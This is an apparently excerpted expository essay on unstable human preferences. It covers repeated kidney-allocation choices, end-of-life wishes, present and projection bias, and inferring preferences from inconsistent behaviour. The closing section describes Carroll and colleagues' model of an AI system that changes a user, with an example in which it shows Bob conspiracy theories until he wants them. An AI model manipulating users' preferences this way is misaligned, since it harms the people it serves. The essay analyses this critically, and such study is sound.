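Boerstler and colleagues asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They ran up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. To make the repeated pairs harder to recognise, the researchers randomly swapped the patients' positions on the screen and reordered the facts about them. They analysed the answers of 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

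They define a person's stability on a pair as the share of times she chose the patient she chose more often. Eight times out of ten is 80 per cent stability, and the other 20 per cent counts as changed answers. Stability corresponds to 1 − p in the simple model, not to the chance that two answers differ. The score ignores the order of the answers. Someone who picks patient A in the first eight sessions and patient B in the last two gets the same score as someone whose two Bs are scattered among the ten sessions, although only the first pattern suggests a change of mind. The score also slightly overstates the stability of inconsistent people, since a person who tossed a coin ten times would score 62 per cent on average.

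On pairs designed to be easy, answers were about 99 per cent stable. On controversial pairs, the average share of changed answers was around 10–18 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 10–15 per cent according to its discussion. On the four pairs that clearly divided the participants, it was 10 to 14 per cent. If everyone changed 14 per cent of their answers, any two answers from the same person to the same pair would differ about 24 per cent of the time. The real figure is somewhat lower because people varied greatly in how consistent they were. Some always gave the same answer to a controversial pair, while others split their answers evenly, and only five of the 52 people in the second study were consistent on all six pairs.

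Carelessness does not explain these results well, since careless people would also have made mistakes on the easy pairs. When the second study asked people to confirm every choice, they changed fewer than 2 per cent of the repeated ones. They were not rushing either, since on each of the three controversial pairs in that study they took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, for example 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. The amount of information does not seem to be the cause either, because one easy pair differed in as many respects as the controversial ones.

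The best predictor of stability was how close the decision was. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight she gave to each fact, such as the years of life a patient would gain or the number of elderly dependents. They added these up into a priority score for each patient. Answers to controversial pairs were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability. This fits well with the response times, though the researchers acknowledge that it does not prove that close decisions cause instability.

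They used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for analysing choices between pairs, which sets the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal to the gap between the scores. A gap of 2.2 gives a p of 0.9, a gap of 0.4 gives 0.6, and no gap gives 0.5. So a person whose weights never change will answer easy questions consistently but will often change her answers to hard ones, where the scores are close. She may be indifferent between the two patients in a hard question, though Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients are not indifferent to the result.

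The researchers also tested whether the weights changed. They trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from different sessions with the same person agreed on 80 per cent of pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 73 per cent. Some disagreement is inevitable when models are trained on so few answers, so the researchers ran the same procedure on simulated participants who always followed one rule. Those models agreed on 89 per cent of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues take this gap between 89 and 80 per cent as evidence that people change how they decide. But the real participants may have made many errors, which the simulation left out. A fairer comparison would have included errors at the rate people showed on the repeated pairs.

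### A larger study of change and prediction

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Each session again had 60 pairs, and six of them appeared twice in every session. Using the same definition of stability, people changed 6–20 per cent of their answers on average, and they changed more answers on pairs with harder trade-offs.

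Showing each pair twice per session makes it possible to compare mismatches within a session with mismatches between sessions. Neither team reports that comparison, because both combine all the repetitions into one stability score. Keswani and colleagues instead measured how much each person's fitted models from different sessions agreed beyond chance. Agreement was lower when the sessions were further apart. This suggests some real change even within a fortnight, because error at a constant rate would not cause such a decline, but the correlation is weak (−0.12).

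They also divided people by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median. Fifty-five people had unstable answers but stable models, as one would expect from random errors around a fixed set of weights. The 196 people with stable answers relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. Whether their later answers deserve more trust depends on which explanation is right, and therefore on what makes a change of preference legitimate.

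The other 153 people, with unstable answers and unstable models, are harder to interpret. The weights fitted to their choices changed a lot between sessions, and the researchers report that this change increased strongly over time. However, their measure adds each session's change to the total so far, so it can only go up. A person who answered partly at random would also seem to have new weights every session. The researchers accept that randomness may play a part, and note that these people answered faster than the 55 whose models were stable.

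Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained several AI models on some of the answers and tested them on the rest. When they trained a small neural network separately for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. With GPT-2, an early language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. These differences are not in themselves evidence of change, because if someone departs from her usual answers 20 per cent of the time, even a perfect model of those answers will be wrong 20 per cent of the time.

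A better test was to train a model on one session and track its errors in the later ones. Among the people who were unstable on both counts, models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions made more errors over time, and the increase for the second narrowly missed statistical significance. If people had fixed preferences and a constant rate of error, the model's error rate would have stayed level. So something did change, but it may have been people's patience with the study, since growing carelessness would also raise the model's error rate.

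Choices alone can't show whether a mismatch between repeated answers is random error or a real change. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about similar kidney decisions and asked them to explain their reasoning. Four changed their opinions during the conversation. Some mismatches within a single session may therefore be real changes too, and a method that counts them all as error will underestimate how much people change.

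### Wishes about medical treatment over months and years

Two weeks is a short time to look for changes in what people value. Much of the evidence over longer periods comes from medicine, because patients often record in advance whether they would want treatments such as mechanical ventilation. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues point out in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014) that this practice assumes people's choices will stay the same even when their health changes.

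In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) say that earlier reviews supported the assumption that these wishes are stable, but drew on studies that asked people only twice and at short intervals. Their own review covers 25 studies with 5,711 seriously ill patients. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. They conclude that such wishes are unstable, and that doctors should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes instead of relying on what a patient wrote earlier.

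The share of patients who change their answer at least once, which is the measure they use, grows with the number of times people are asked. The studies asked between two and seven times. At p = 0.9, seven askings would produce at least one change in 52 per cent of patients with fixed wishes. Murali and colleagues found that the share who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional asking, and they take this as a sign of how dynamic the preferences are. But in the fixed-preference model at p = 0.9, going from two askings to seven also adds about 7 points per asking, so random error could produce the whole pattern. The length of the follow-up made no significant difference, which is surprising if wishes really drift over time, though the regression used only 15 studies and could easily have missed an effect.

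The better evidence for real change is that some changes followed events in patients' lives. In one study in the review, patients who had recently been in hospital were likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who felt hopeless tended to move towards preferring quality of life over length of life. In a third, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. Random error would not shift answers in a particular direction after a hospital stay or among patients with a false belief. Still, these are different sorts of change. Patients who misunderstood their prognosis might change back if a doctor explained it, and hopelessness may pass.

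Some wishes are also more stable than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers asked frail older people three times over 24 weeks how important various aims were to them. At least 80 per cent were consistent about each of five aims, including being comfortable, staying independent and supporting the people close to them, but only 61 per cent were consistent about the importance of extending their lives. If p were 0.9, 73 per cent of people would be consistent across three answers, so error at that rate is not enough to explain the result for extending life. A p of about 0.85 would be enough, and is plausible if many of these people found the question hard.

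Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, reviewed 40 studies of older people and described those whose wishes about treatment and place of death change as "a significant minority". Most of the studies counted changes in wishes about particular treatments. Few followed people over time and asked them to explain the changes. The research includes few people over 80 and few people from ethnic minorities.

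### People's forecasts of their own change

Researchers have reason to be cautious about saving time by asking people whether their preferences will last. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past decade, how much they would change in the next, or both. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. They were also willing to pay too much for future chances to enjoy the things they liked now.

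Jarrett (2013), writing for the British Psychological Society, objected that the researchers had not recorded people's predictions and returned ten years later to check them. Instead, they mainly compared some people's predictions with other people's memories of the past decade, so the gap could arise because people exaggerate how much they have changed.

Predictions of future ratings can also hide expected change, for a statistical reason. Suppose a woman rates her love of travel at 6 out of 10, and in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 4 or 8. If someone asks her to predict it, her best single guess is 6. That guess makes it look as if she expects no change, even though her rating is certain to change by two points.

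The same ambiguity appears in a later dispute over data that followed the same people over time. Harris and Busseri (2019) reported that most people in a sample of American adults had either predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalysed the data using the absolute size of each person's change over ten years, and found strong support for the illusion. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied that the two teams disagreed because one had counted gains and losses as opposites, while the other had measured only the size of each change. For example, if half the people gain two points and the other half lose two, the average change is zero, so a forecast of no change matches the average even though it is wrong for every person.

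Random error also inflates absolute change. If each rating is typically off by a point in either direction, two ratings ten years apart will differ by about a point even when the person has not changed. A person who makes a forecast just after rating herself largely avoids this problem, so the absolute measure would show some "illusion" even among people who forecast perfectly. Life satisfaction is also not a preference, so these data are weak evidence of how well people foresee changes in what they want. The evidence is enough reason to distrust someone's assurance that she will always want what she wants now, but it does not show that most people are biased.

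### Averaging, discarding and modelling the differences

Averaging treats a person's answers as repeated measurements of one fixed preference, with independent errors. When this is true, it works well for clear preferences. If someone gives their usual answer 90 per cent of the time, the majority of three answers will match it 97 per cent of the time, but this falls to 57 per cent if they give it only 55 per cent of the time. Repetition therefore helps least with close decisions, which Boerstler and colleagues note reveal the most about where a person draws the line between two options. Pooling many people's answers does not remove the difficulty. On one of their controversial pairs, 53 per cent of all choices favoured the same patient, but they doubt that this is a real majority view because individuals departed from their own usual answer about 14 per cent of the time.

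Keeping only the latest answer assumes that the preference may have changed and that the new one replaces the old. If it has not changed, this throws away useful measurements and lowers the chance of recording the usual answer from 97 to 90 per cent. Discarding the earliest answers instead assumes that people were still learning what the questions involved. Dropping participants who contradict themselves assumes that they were not paying attention. The kidney studies are evidence against doing this as a general rule, because people contradicted themselves mostly on hard questions, and in Boerstler and colleagues' second study they took longer when they did so. Dropping them would leave a sample of people who found the questions easy.

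A statistical model can estimate error and change together, but it requires assumptions, such as that preferences stay fixed within a session. Keswani and colleagues discuss several methods for training AI systems on unstable answers. Some give more weight to recent choices, which suits real change, and others are designed to tolerate noisy answers, which suits error. But if people draw from a mixture of preferences, "70 per cent fruit, 30 per cent cake" may fully describe what someone wants, with no error to remove.

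Keswani and colleagues want researchers to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices, which would help to distinguish people who are tired from those who have reconsidered. But people's accounts of their own decisions may be inaccurate. Participants who had finished all five sessions rated how much each fact about the patients had influenced them. The ratings matched choices least well among people with the most stable answers, who said they had considered more facts than their choices seemed to reflect.

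## Preferences that reverse as an outcome comes nearer

Some contradictions are too regular to be random error. Suppose the man at the cake trolley orders fruit in advance on ten Mondays in a row, then takes cake each Friday. If he liked the two equally and chose at random, the chance of this pattern would be about one in a million. If he wants fruit nine times in ten when he chooses ahead, and cake nine times in ten when he can see it, the chance is 12 per cent.

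The economist Strotz gave an early and influential account of such reversals in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined a person who plans her spending over several years and later looks at the plan again. He argued that she will generally want to change it, even if her income and tastes have turned out as she expected and she has learned nothing new.

### Why a plan looks worse when its date arrives

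These reversals happen because of how people discount, which means giving a benefit less weight because it comes later. Strotz separates two reasons for giving a future date more or less weight. He might care more about drinking champagne next 26 September because it is his birthday, or less because it is months away. Only the effect of distance changes as the date approaches.

Giving later years less weight doesn't make a person change her plans if each extra year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. If a woman gives 1958 nine-tenths of the weight of 1957, both in 1956 and in 1957, she will divide her money between those years in the same way each time. Strotz proved that, in his model, only this constant rate guarantees that a person will keep to her plans. He saw no reason why people should naturally discount in this way. He supposed that most of us are born overvaluing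 whatever is close, and that our parents teach us to plan more steadily.

Economists often represent this tendency with a formula that Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, trace to a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the utility a person gets now, u₁ is the utility she gets one period later, and so on. The number δ represents ordinary discounting at a constant rate. The number β, which is at most 1, reduces all later utilities by the same proportion. A β below 1 represents present bias, and a β of 1 describes Strotz's consistent planner.

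With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, a person choosing between a reward worth 10 today and one worth 15 tomorrow takes the 10, because the later reward counts for only 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. If she chooses between them a week in advance, both rewards are delayed, so they count for 5 and 7.5, and she prefers the 15. The same reversal occurs if the earlier reward is worth anything between 7.5 and 15.

The man at lunch can reverse his choice even though he would receive fruit or cake at the same moment, because the pleasure of cake comes sooner than the benefits of fruit. Read and van Leeuwen treat such foods as streams of utility. In their illustration, a "virtue" gives 25 when a person receives it and 200 in the next period, and a "vice" gives 100 in each. With the same β and δ, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 at the trolley and cake is worth 100 + 50 = 150. One period earlier, fruit is worth 112.5 and cake is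 worth 100, so he prefers fruit in advance but cake at the trolley.

Another common formula, hyperbolic discounting, divides a benefit by one plus its delay. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. Under this formula, her preference switches nine days before the first payment is due. Under the β formula, it switches only when that payment becomes immediate. If a researcher asked her two days before the first payment, she would choose the $100 under the hyperbolic formula but the $110 under the β formula. A researcher who asks people for their preferences in advance therefore needs to specify how far in advance.

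### Why one day's answers cannot show a reversal

Suppose a researcher meets people only once and asks them to choose between 10 today and 15 tomorrow, and then between 10 in a week and 15 in eight days. Someone who picks 10 today but 15 in eight days may still keep to her patient plan when the week is up. She might have no present bias but think there is a 50 per cent chance that the researcher is a fraud who will never return. A reward today is certain, so the 10 is worth 10 to her, while the 15 promised for tomorrow is worth 7.5. Both of the later rewards depend on the researcher's honesty, so they are worth 5 and 7.5. These are the same values as under present bias. But if the researcher returns a week later with the money, she stops doubting him and waits another day for the 15, as she had planned.

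Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that this example brings apart:

- Stationarity: on any given day, moving two rewards further away by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Time invariance: a person who faces the same choice at the same distances on a different day ranks the rewards in the same way.
- Time consistency: a person ranks two rewards with fixed calendar dates in the same way whenever she considers them.

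Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose a woman's preferences are stationary and time-invariant, and on Monday she prefers 15 on Saturday to 10 on Friday. Time invariance implies that on Friday she will prefer 15 in five days to 10 in four. Stationarity implies that she will then also prefer 15 tomorrow to 10 today, so she keeps Monday's ranking.

The questions asked on a single day test only stationarity. They show whether a person will keep to her plans only if we assume time invariance, which we can't check without asking her again on a later day. The woman who suspected a fraud fails both stationarity and time invariance, yet she is time-consistent. There is also nothing wrong with failing stationarity. Strotz may want champagne on his birthday more than on the day before, without preferring the later of two ordinary days in October. The philosopher Wolfgang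 Schwarz, who discusses a similar case about wine, thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none.

Halevy tested all three properties on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student completed a list of choices between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. A second list offered the same choices with both payments delayed by four weeks. Four weeks later, the students completed the first list again, and its two payment dates were now the same as those on the second list. On each list, Halevy recorded the smallest later payment a student would wait for.

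Suppose that on the first day someone asks for $103 to wait, both on the list that starts immediately and on the list for future dates. Her preferences are stationary, but if she asks for $107 when the fourth week arrives, she has still abandoned her plan. Another person asks on the first day for $106 on the immediate list and $102 on the future one. She looks present-biased that day, but she keeps to her plan if she asks for $102 again when the future dates arrive.

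Students in the main experiment knew that either their earlier or their later decision about the fourth week might determine their payment. This could have encouraged them to choose the same thing twice to reduce risk. In a follow-up experiment with a five-week gap, only the later decision determined payment, and the students did not know in advance that they would choose again.

| Properties satisfied | Kept to earlier ranking? | Main experiment (117 students) | Follow-up (59 students) |
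|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Yes | 35% | 37% |
| Time consistency only | Yes | 13% | 5% |
| Stationarity only | No | 21% | 20% |
| Time invariance only | No | 10% | 10% |
| None | No | 21% | 27% |

In the main experiment, 48 per cent of students were time-consistent, and in the follow-up 42 per cent were. Counting amounts a dollar apart as equal raises the figures to 60 and 56 per cent. A researcher who used only the first day's answers to predict who would keep to their plans would have been wrong about 40 of the 117 students. Of these, 25 looked consistent but changed their plans, and 15 looked inconsistent but kept to them.

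The results fit the simple present-bias formula poorly. It predicts that a student will be equally impatient about immediate payments on both days and more patient about distant ones. Only three students in the main experiment and five in the follow-up showed that pattern. Of the 61 who changed in the main experiment, 37 became more impatient when the date arrived and 24 became more patient. Random error would produce a roughly even split, and the observed split does not differ significantly from an even one. Halevy did not give students the same list twice on one day, so we can't tell how many of the changes were errors.

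Some of the impatient students may also have needed cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment on at least one of the two immediate $100 lists, including 18 of the 37 who became more impatient. A student who has run out of money in the fourth week has a good reason to take $100 at once, even if her values have not changed. Strotz thought the pay-day sprees of poorer Americans came from bad planning, but Halevy's result suggests first asking how long they had been short of money.

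Money is an awkward test of the formula because u₀ is what a person enjoys now, and she can receive $100 today and spend it in June. Halevy mentions an experiment in which people changed their plans about unpleasant work but not about money, and he attributes the difference to details of the design. Halevy's own study is good evidence that one-day surveys are unreliable, but weaker evidence that present bias is rare.

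### Misjudging what one will want

Read and van Leeuwen tested time consistency with food. They approached employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam and offered each person a free snack, to arrive at an agreed time the following week. The choice was between fruit and snacks such as chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Some people chose in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry, and others chose just after lunch. Within each group, some would receive the snack in the late afternoon and others after lunch. The analysis covers 200 people, with 50 in each of the four combinations. This is how many chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead:

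| | Will be hungry next week | Will have just eaten next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Has just eaten | 56% | 26% |

The difference between the columns makes sense because people expect to want something more filling when they are hungry. The difference between the rows is harder to justify. Everyone in the left-hand column was going to get the snack in the late afternoon, but those who were hungry while choosing picked junk food 22 percentage points more often. In the right-hand column the difference is 16 points. People seem to have let their present appetite influence their choice even though it was irrelevant.

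Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, propose a model of this mistake. They suppose that people foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. If s is the state a person will be in, such as hunger, and s′ is the state she is in now, her prediction of how much she will enjoy c is

predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

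With α = 0 she predicts her future tastes correctly, and with α = 1 she assumes they will not change. The formula describes utilities, not percentages of people, so applying it to the snack choices gives only a rough estimate of the error. α is about 0.4 for people who had just eaten and were choosing for an afternoon when they would be hungry, and about 0.3 for hungry people choosing for a time after lunch.

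Projection bias can produce the man's reversal at the cake trolley without any present bias. Suppose cake is worth 10 to him when he is hungry and 4 when he is full, fruit is worth 8 either way, and α is 0.5. On Monday, after a large lunch, he predicts that Friday's cake will be worth 7, so he chooses fruit for Friday. On Friday he is hungry, the cake is worth 10, and he takes it. If the cake does him no later harm, Friday's choice is right and Monday's was a mistake. If present bias had produced the same two choices, Friday's would, if anything, be the mistake.

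When Read and van Leeuwen came back with the snacks, they let people change their minds. Far more people chose unhealthy snacks than a week earlier. Both choices were for the same snack on the same day, so the change directly violates time consistency. Misjudged hunger can explain some of it, but not the change among people who were about equally hungry on both occasions. Read and van Leeuwen predicted that present bias would increase unhealthy choices in those groups too, and they report strong support for their main predictions. Misjudged hunger and present bias therefore both seem to have contributed.

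Projection bias also affects serious medical choices. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people who were not on long-term dialysis rated life with it at 0.39, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. The two groups might have used the scale differently, but other researchers found that a more precise scale made the gap larger. Another study followed individual patients waiting for a kidney transplant. Those who received one were less well off than they had predicted, and those who did not were better off than they had predicted. A healthy person who refuses dialysis in an advance directive may therefore be rejecting a life that she would find more acceptable than she expects.

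The later self does not always know best. In one of Loewenstein and colleagues' examples, a stressed student starts smoking and plans to quit when she graduates, without realising how strong her craving will be by then. When she graduates, she understands the craving, but it may also distort her view of how she would feel after a year without cigarettes. The general pattern also has exceptions. People expect to get used to noise, but some studies find that it irritates them more over time.

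### Inferring preferences from inconsistent planners

Inverse reinforcement learning, a technique from AI research, uses a person's observed behaviour to infer a reward function that would explain it. Many versions assume that people choose the best option apart from occasional random errors. Evans and colleagues point out that this assumption goes wrong for someone who smokes every day and wishes he didn't. Treating every cigarette as the best choice he could see leads to the conclusion that he likes smoking more than being healthy, and more data will only strengthen that conclusion.

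They built a model that allows for two kinds of inconsistent planner: a naive one, who assumes he will keep his present ranking, and a sophisticated one, who knows he won't. In their example, a hungry person walks through a small grid of streets towards a vegetarian cafe, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The model uses hyperbolic discounting, but the arithmetic is easier with the β formula. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 and the cafe, one step further on, is worth 15.

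At the start, both meals are in the future, so the doughnut counts for 5 and the vegetarian meal for 7.5. The naive planner sets off for the cafe by the short route, reaches the doughnut shop, compares 10 with 7.5 and goes in. The sophisticated planner foresees that the short route would end in a doughnut, which counts for 5. A longer route avoids the shop but reduces the value of the cafe trip to 13, which counts for 6.5 at the start, so he takes the longer route. The two planners assign the same values to the meals but eat in different places. An observer who only counted meals would say that one prefers doughnuts and the other prefers vegetarian food.

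The model of Evans and colleagues uses the route as evidence too. It covers many possible people, who differ in how much they value each meal, which places they believe are open, how steeply they discount, how randomly they act, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. It calculates how likely each person would be to take the observed route, then gives more probability to those who would be more likely to take it.

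In one test the same person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once, taking a detour on the way to the cafe. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the cafe. A version without time inconsistency inferred that he prefers doughnuts and treated the cafe visit as an error. Evans and colleagues asked 50 human judges which he prefers, and 54 per cent chose the cafe. They present this as agreement with the model, but their margin of error was seven points, so the judges may have been evenly divided. The test still shows that the option a person chooses more often need not be the best guess at what he prefers.

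The judges' explanations depended on what they knew about the walker. Another group, who learned that he knew the area and had gone to the cafe before, rated temptation the best explanation of the trip that ended at a doughnut shop. Without that information, people more often suggested that he hadn't known about a closer doughnut shop, or that he liked this one better.

The model's answer also depends on what the researcher counts as a preference. Evans and colleagues define the walker's preferences as his utility before any discounting, so they treat the extra pull of a nearby doughnut as a bias. Another researcher could use the same equations but count that pull as part of what the walker wants, and no route he took through the grid would show which researcher was right.

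Mindermann and Armstrong proved a general version of this. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. Any reward function at all can explain any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. Besides the explanations already given, the man's ten weeks of fruit and cake fit these:

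- He wants to order fruit on Mondays and eat cake on Fridays, and he chooses perfectly.
- He wants nothing in particular and acts from habit.
- He wants the opposite of everything he does, and he always picks the worst option.

The last account is absurd, but preferring simpler explanations does not rule it out. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and the absurd accounts do very well on this measure. Once a program describes what the man does, it takes very little extra code to add that he wants to do exactly that. It also takes very little to reverse the sign of both his wants and his planner, so simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible account of his wants from its exact opposite. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture, with informal arguments, that a sensible account is longer than the absurd ones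 because it has to specify how much each bias affects him and when. The result about reversed signs does not depend on this conjecture.

We could ask the man whether he regrets the cake, but his answer would help only because we assume that regret is a better guide than appetite to what he wants. Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions like this normative, since no observation can establish them. They still leave room for inference, because a method that included the right normative assumptions could learn the rest from data. People often agree about when someone is acting against his own interests, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

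One could assume that people get better at getting what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. In one of their two settings the learner is "no-regret", meaning roughly that the average amount he loses by not following the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In the other, his choices gradually approach the best ones, apart from some randomness. They prove that certain methods of inferring preferences work in these settings, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

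The assumption that a person is learning what they like would suit someone new to a city who tries several bad restaurants before settling on a good one, since her later choices are better evidence of her tastes than her first ones. It suits the man at the dessert trolley less well. If he wants to be healthy, he is no closer to it in the tenth week than in the first, but an observer who assumed he was learning would take his steady habit of eating cake as evidence that he had found what he wanted.

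### Economists' verdicts on which self is right

Strotz doubted that anyone could say which of a person's conflicting rankings was right. Economists usually treat a consumer's own choices as the standard for what is good for her, a principle called consumer sovereignty. Strotz thought this principle "has no meaning" for someone who ranks the same options differently at different times, because she is in effect many people with competing claims. Still, in the mid-1950s he would have trusted a Mr Smith to divide his money between 1960 and 1970, because both dates were too far away to tempt him. He was more worried about choices that bring pleasure now and drawbacks later.

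Later economists turned this suggestion into the long-run criterion, which evaluates a person's choices with her own formula but sets β to 1. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin used it in a 1999 study of procrastination. In the example, the criterion values the reward tomorrow at 15 and the reward today at 10, so taking the 10 is a mistake that leaves her 5 worse off. The argument for ranking them this way is that all her selves agree with the ranking except the one who gets the immediate reward. She preferred the 15 on every day of the preceding week, and she will prefer the larger reward again the next time she chooses in advance. In the terms used for Alice, the long-run criterion ranks the options by her now-for-then preference, even when her now-for-now preference conflicts with it.

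The main objection is that a majority of selves may still be wrong about the moment they are judging. Someone planning next month's meals feels no hunger, and may give too little weight to a pleasure that is real when it comes. If the reversal comes from projection bias, as it did for the man who ordered fruit after a large lunch, setting β to 1 corrects a bias he doesn't have and leaves his real mistake in place. A student who takes $100 because she can't pay her rent doesn't have that bias either. The criterion depends on evidence that the person's impatience is a bias, which behaviour alone cannot provide. The criterion also leaves δ unchanged, so it allows steady discounting of the future, including by people who feel little connection to their distant selves.

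B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). An observer should say that a person is better off with one option than with another only if she never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the circumstances, including the date on which she chooses. She takes the 10 when she chooses on the day and the 15 when she chooses a week ahead, so the rule ranks neither above the other. It ranks the later reward higher if that reward is worth more than 20, because she would wait for it on either occasion, and lower if it is worth less than 10, because she never would.

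This avoids taking sides without evidence, but it gives no advice about rewards between 10 and 20, the only ones on which her selves disagree. A stronger present bias widens this range. With β at 0.25, it would run from 10 to 40. Random error is also a problem because, under a strict reading of the rule, one slip among many answers would be enough to discard a preference that never changed. Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to ignore choices that a person made while misunderstanding her options. This helps with plain mistakes, such as ordering mussels without knowing how old they are. But anyone who wants to ignore the choice at the trolley has to argue that the man misunderstood something, even though he can see clearly what he is taking.

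In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that the person has one unchanging preference ranking, which covers menus as well as the items on them. A tempting option can make a menu worse even if she doesn't choose it, because resisting it takes effort. They give each option an ordinary value, u, and a temptation value, v. Choosing an option gives her its u minus the difference between the highest v on the menu and that option's v.

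In the example, suppose u is 10 for the reward today and 15 for the reward tomorrow, and only the immediate reward tempts her. The outcome then depends on how strong the temptation is.

| | Temptation of 3 | Temptation of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 15 is on offer | 15 | 15 |
| Both are on offer and she waits | 12 | 7 |
| Both are on offer and she takes the 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a temptation of 3, she waits, although she would have been better off without the choice. With a temptation of 8, she gives in, and is right to, because waiting would leave her with only 7. A week earlier she would have preferred not to have the option, and she was right then too. So a friend who accepted this account would keep the cake trolley away from the table if he could, but would not try to talk the man out of the cake once the trolley had arrived. Under the long-run criterion, he would also try to talk him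 out of it.

It is hard to show that the effort of resisting temptation makes a person worse off. A sophisticated planner with present bias would also pay to keep the immediate reward off the menu, because he expects to take it and now regards that as a mistake. When the temptation is 8, the full menu is worth 10 and the restricted one 15 on both accounts, so choices between these menus cannot distinguish them. The accounts differ over someone who would resist the temptation and still pays to have it removed, which makes sense only if resisting makes him worse off. A naive planner does not provide this evidence. The man who orders fruit every Monday expects to eat it on Friday, so he has no reason to ask for a table away from the trolley, and his not asking does not show that the cake doesn't tempt him.

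## Which moment's preferences an AI system is trained to satisfy

Bernheim and Rangel's rule can leave two options unranked when a person's selves disagree about them. A developer training an AI system can't leave options unranked, because training requires a score for everything the system does, and every score comes from somebody's evaluation at some moment. The choice of moment matters even more if the system can change the person, as Alice's assistant did.

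Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose evaluation counts. They conclude that each either rewards influence that people may well object to or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

### A decision process with a changeable person

Engineers often describe an AI system's job as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a reward function scores what happened. The system's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score.

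The reward function in this standard model never changes. The version that Carroll and colleagues propose, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- the possible states of the world, s
- the possible cognitive states of the person, θ
- the actions available to the system, a
- the probability of each new pair of s and θ, given the current pair and the action
- a reward function for each θ, which scores any step by the standards of someone in that cognitive state

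A single action can therefore change both the world and the person. Each self can also score steps that it does not live through, so the model can represent now-for-then preferences, which are preferences held now about what happens at another time.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for as long as the system continues, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two Bobs score the system's actions like this:

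| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob does not want to see this material even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob wants to see it even if he stops being one. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. If both Bobs disliked the material, even to different degrees, the case would not be ambiguous, because the same policy would suit both.

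Even if θ is treated as part of the state of the world, so that a single reward function covers both Bobs, the two Bobs still disagree about the same step, and the developer still has to decide whose score goes into the total. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the developer has decided, the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, provided that the state includes the history of the interaction. The difficulty is therefore in choosing the total rather than computing the best policy for it.

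Three of their eight rules are easiest to compare as formulas. Suppose that an interaction lasts n steps, numbered from 0 to n − 1. Let r(θ, t) be the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step t, and let θₜ be the person's actual cognitive state at step t. The system then maximises the expected value of one of these sums:

- Real-time rule: r(θ₀, 0) + r(θ₁, 1) + … + r(θₙ₋₁, n − 1)
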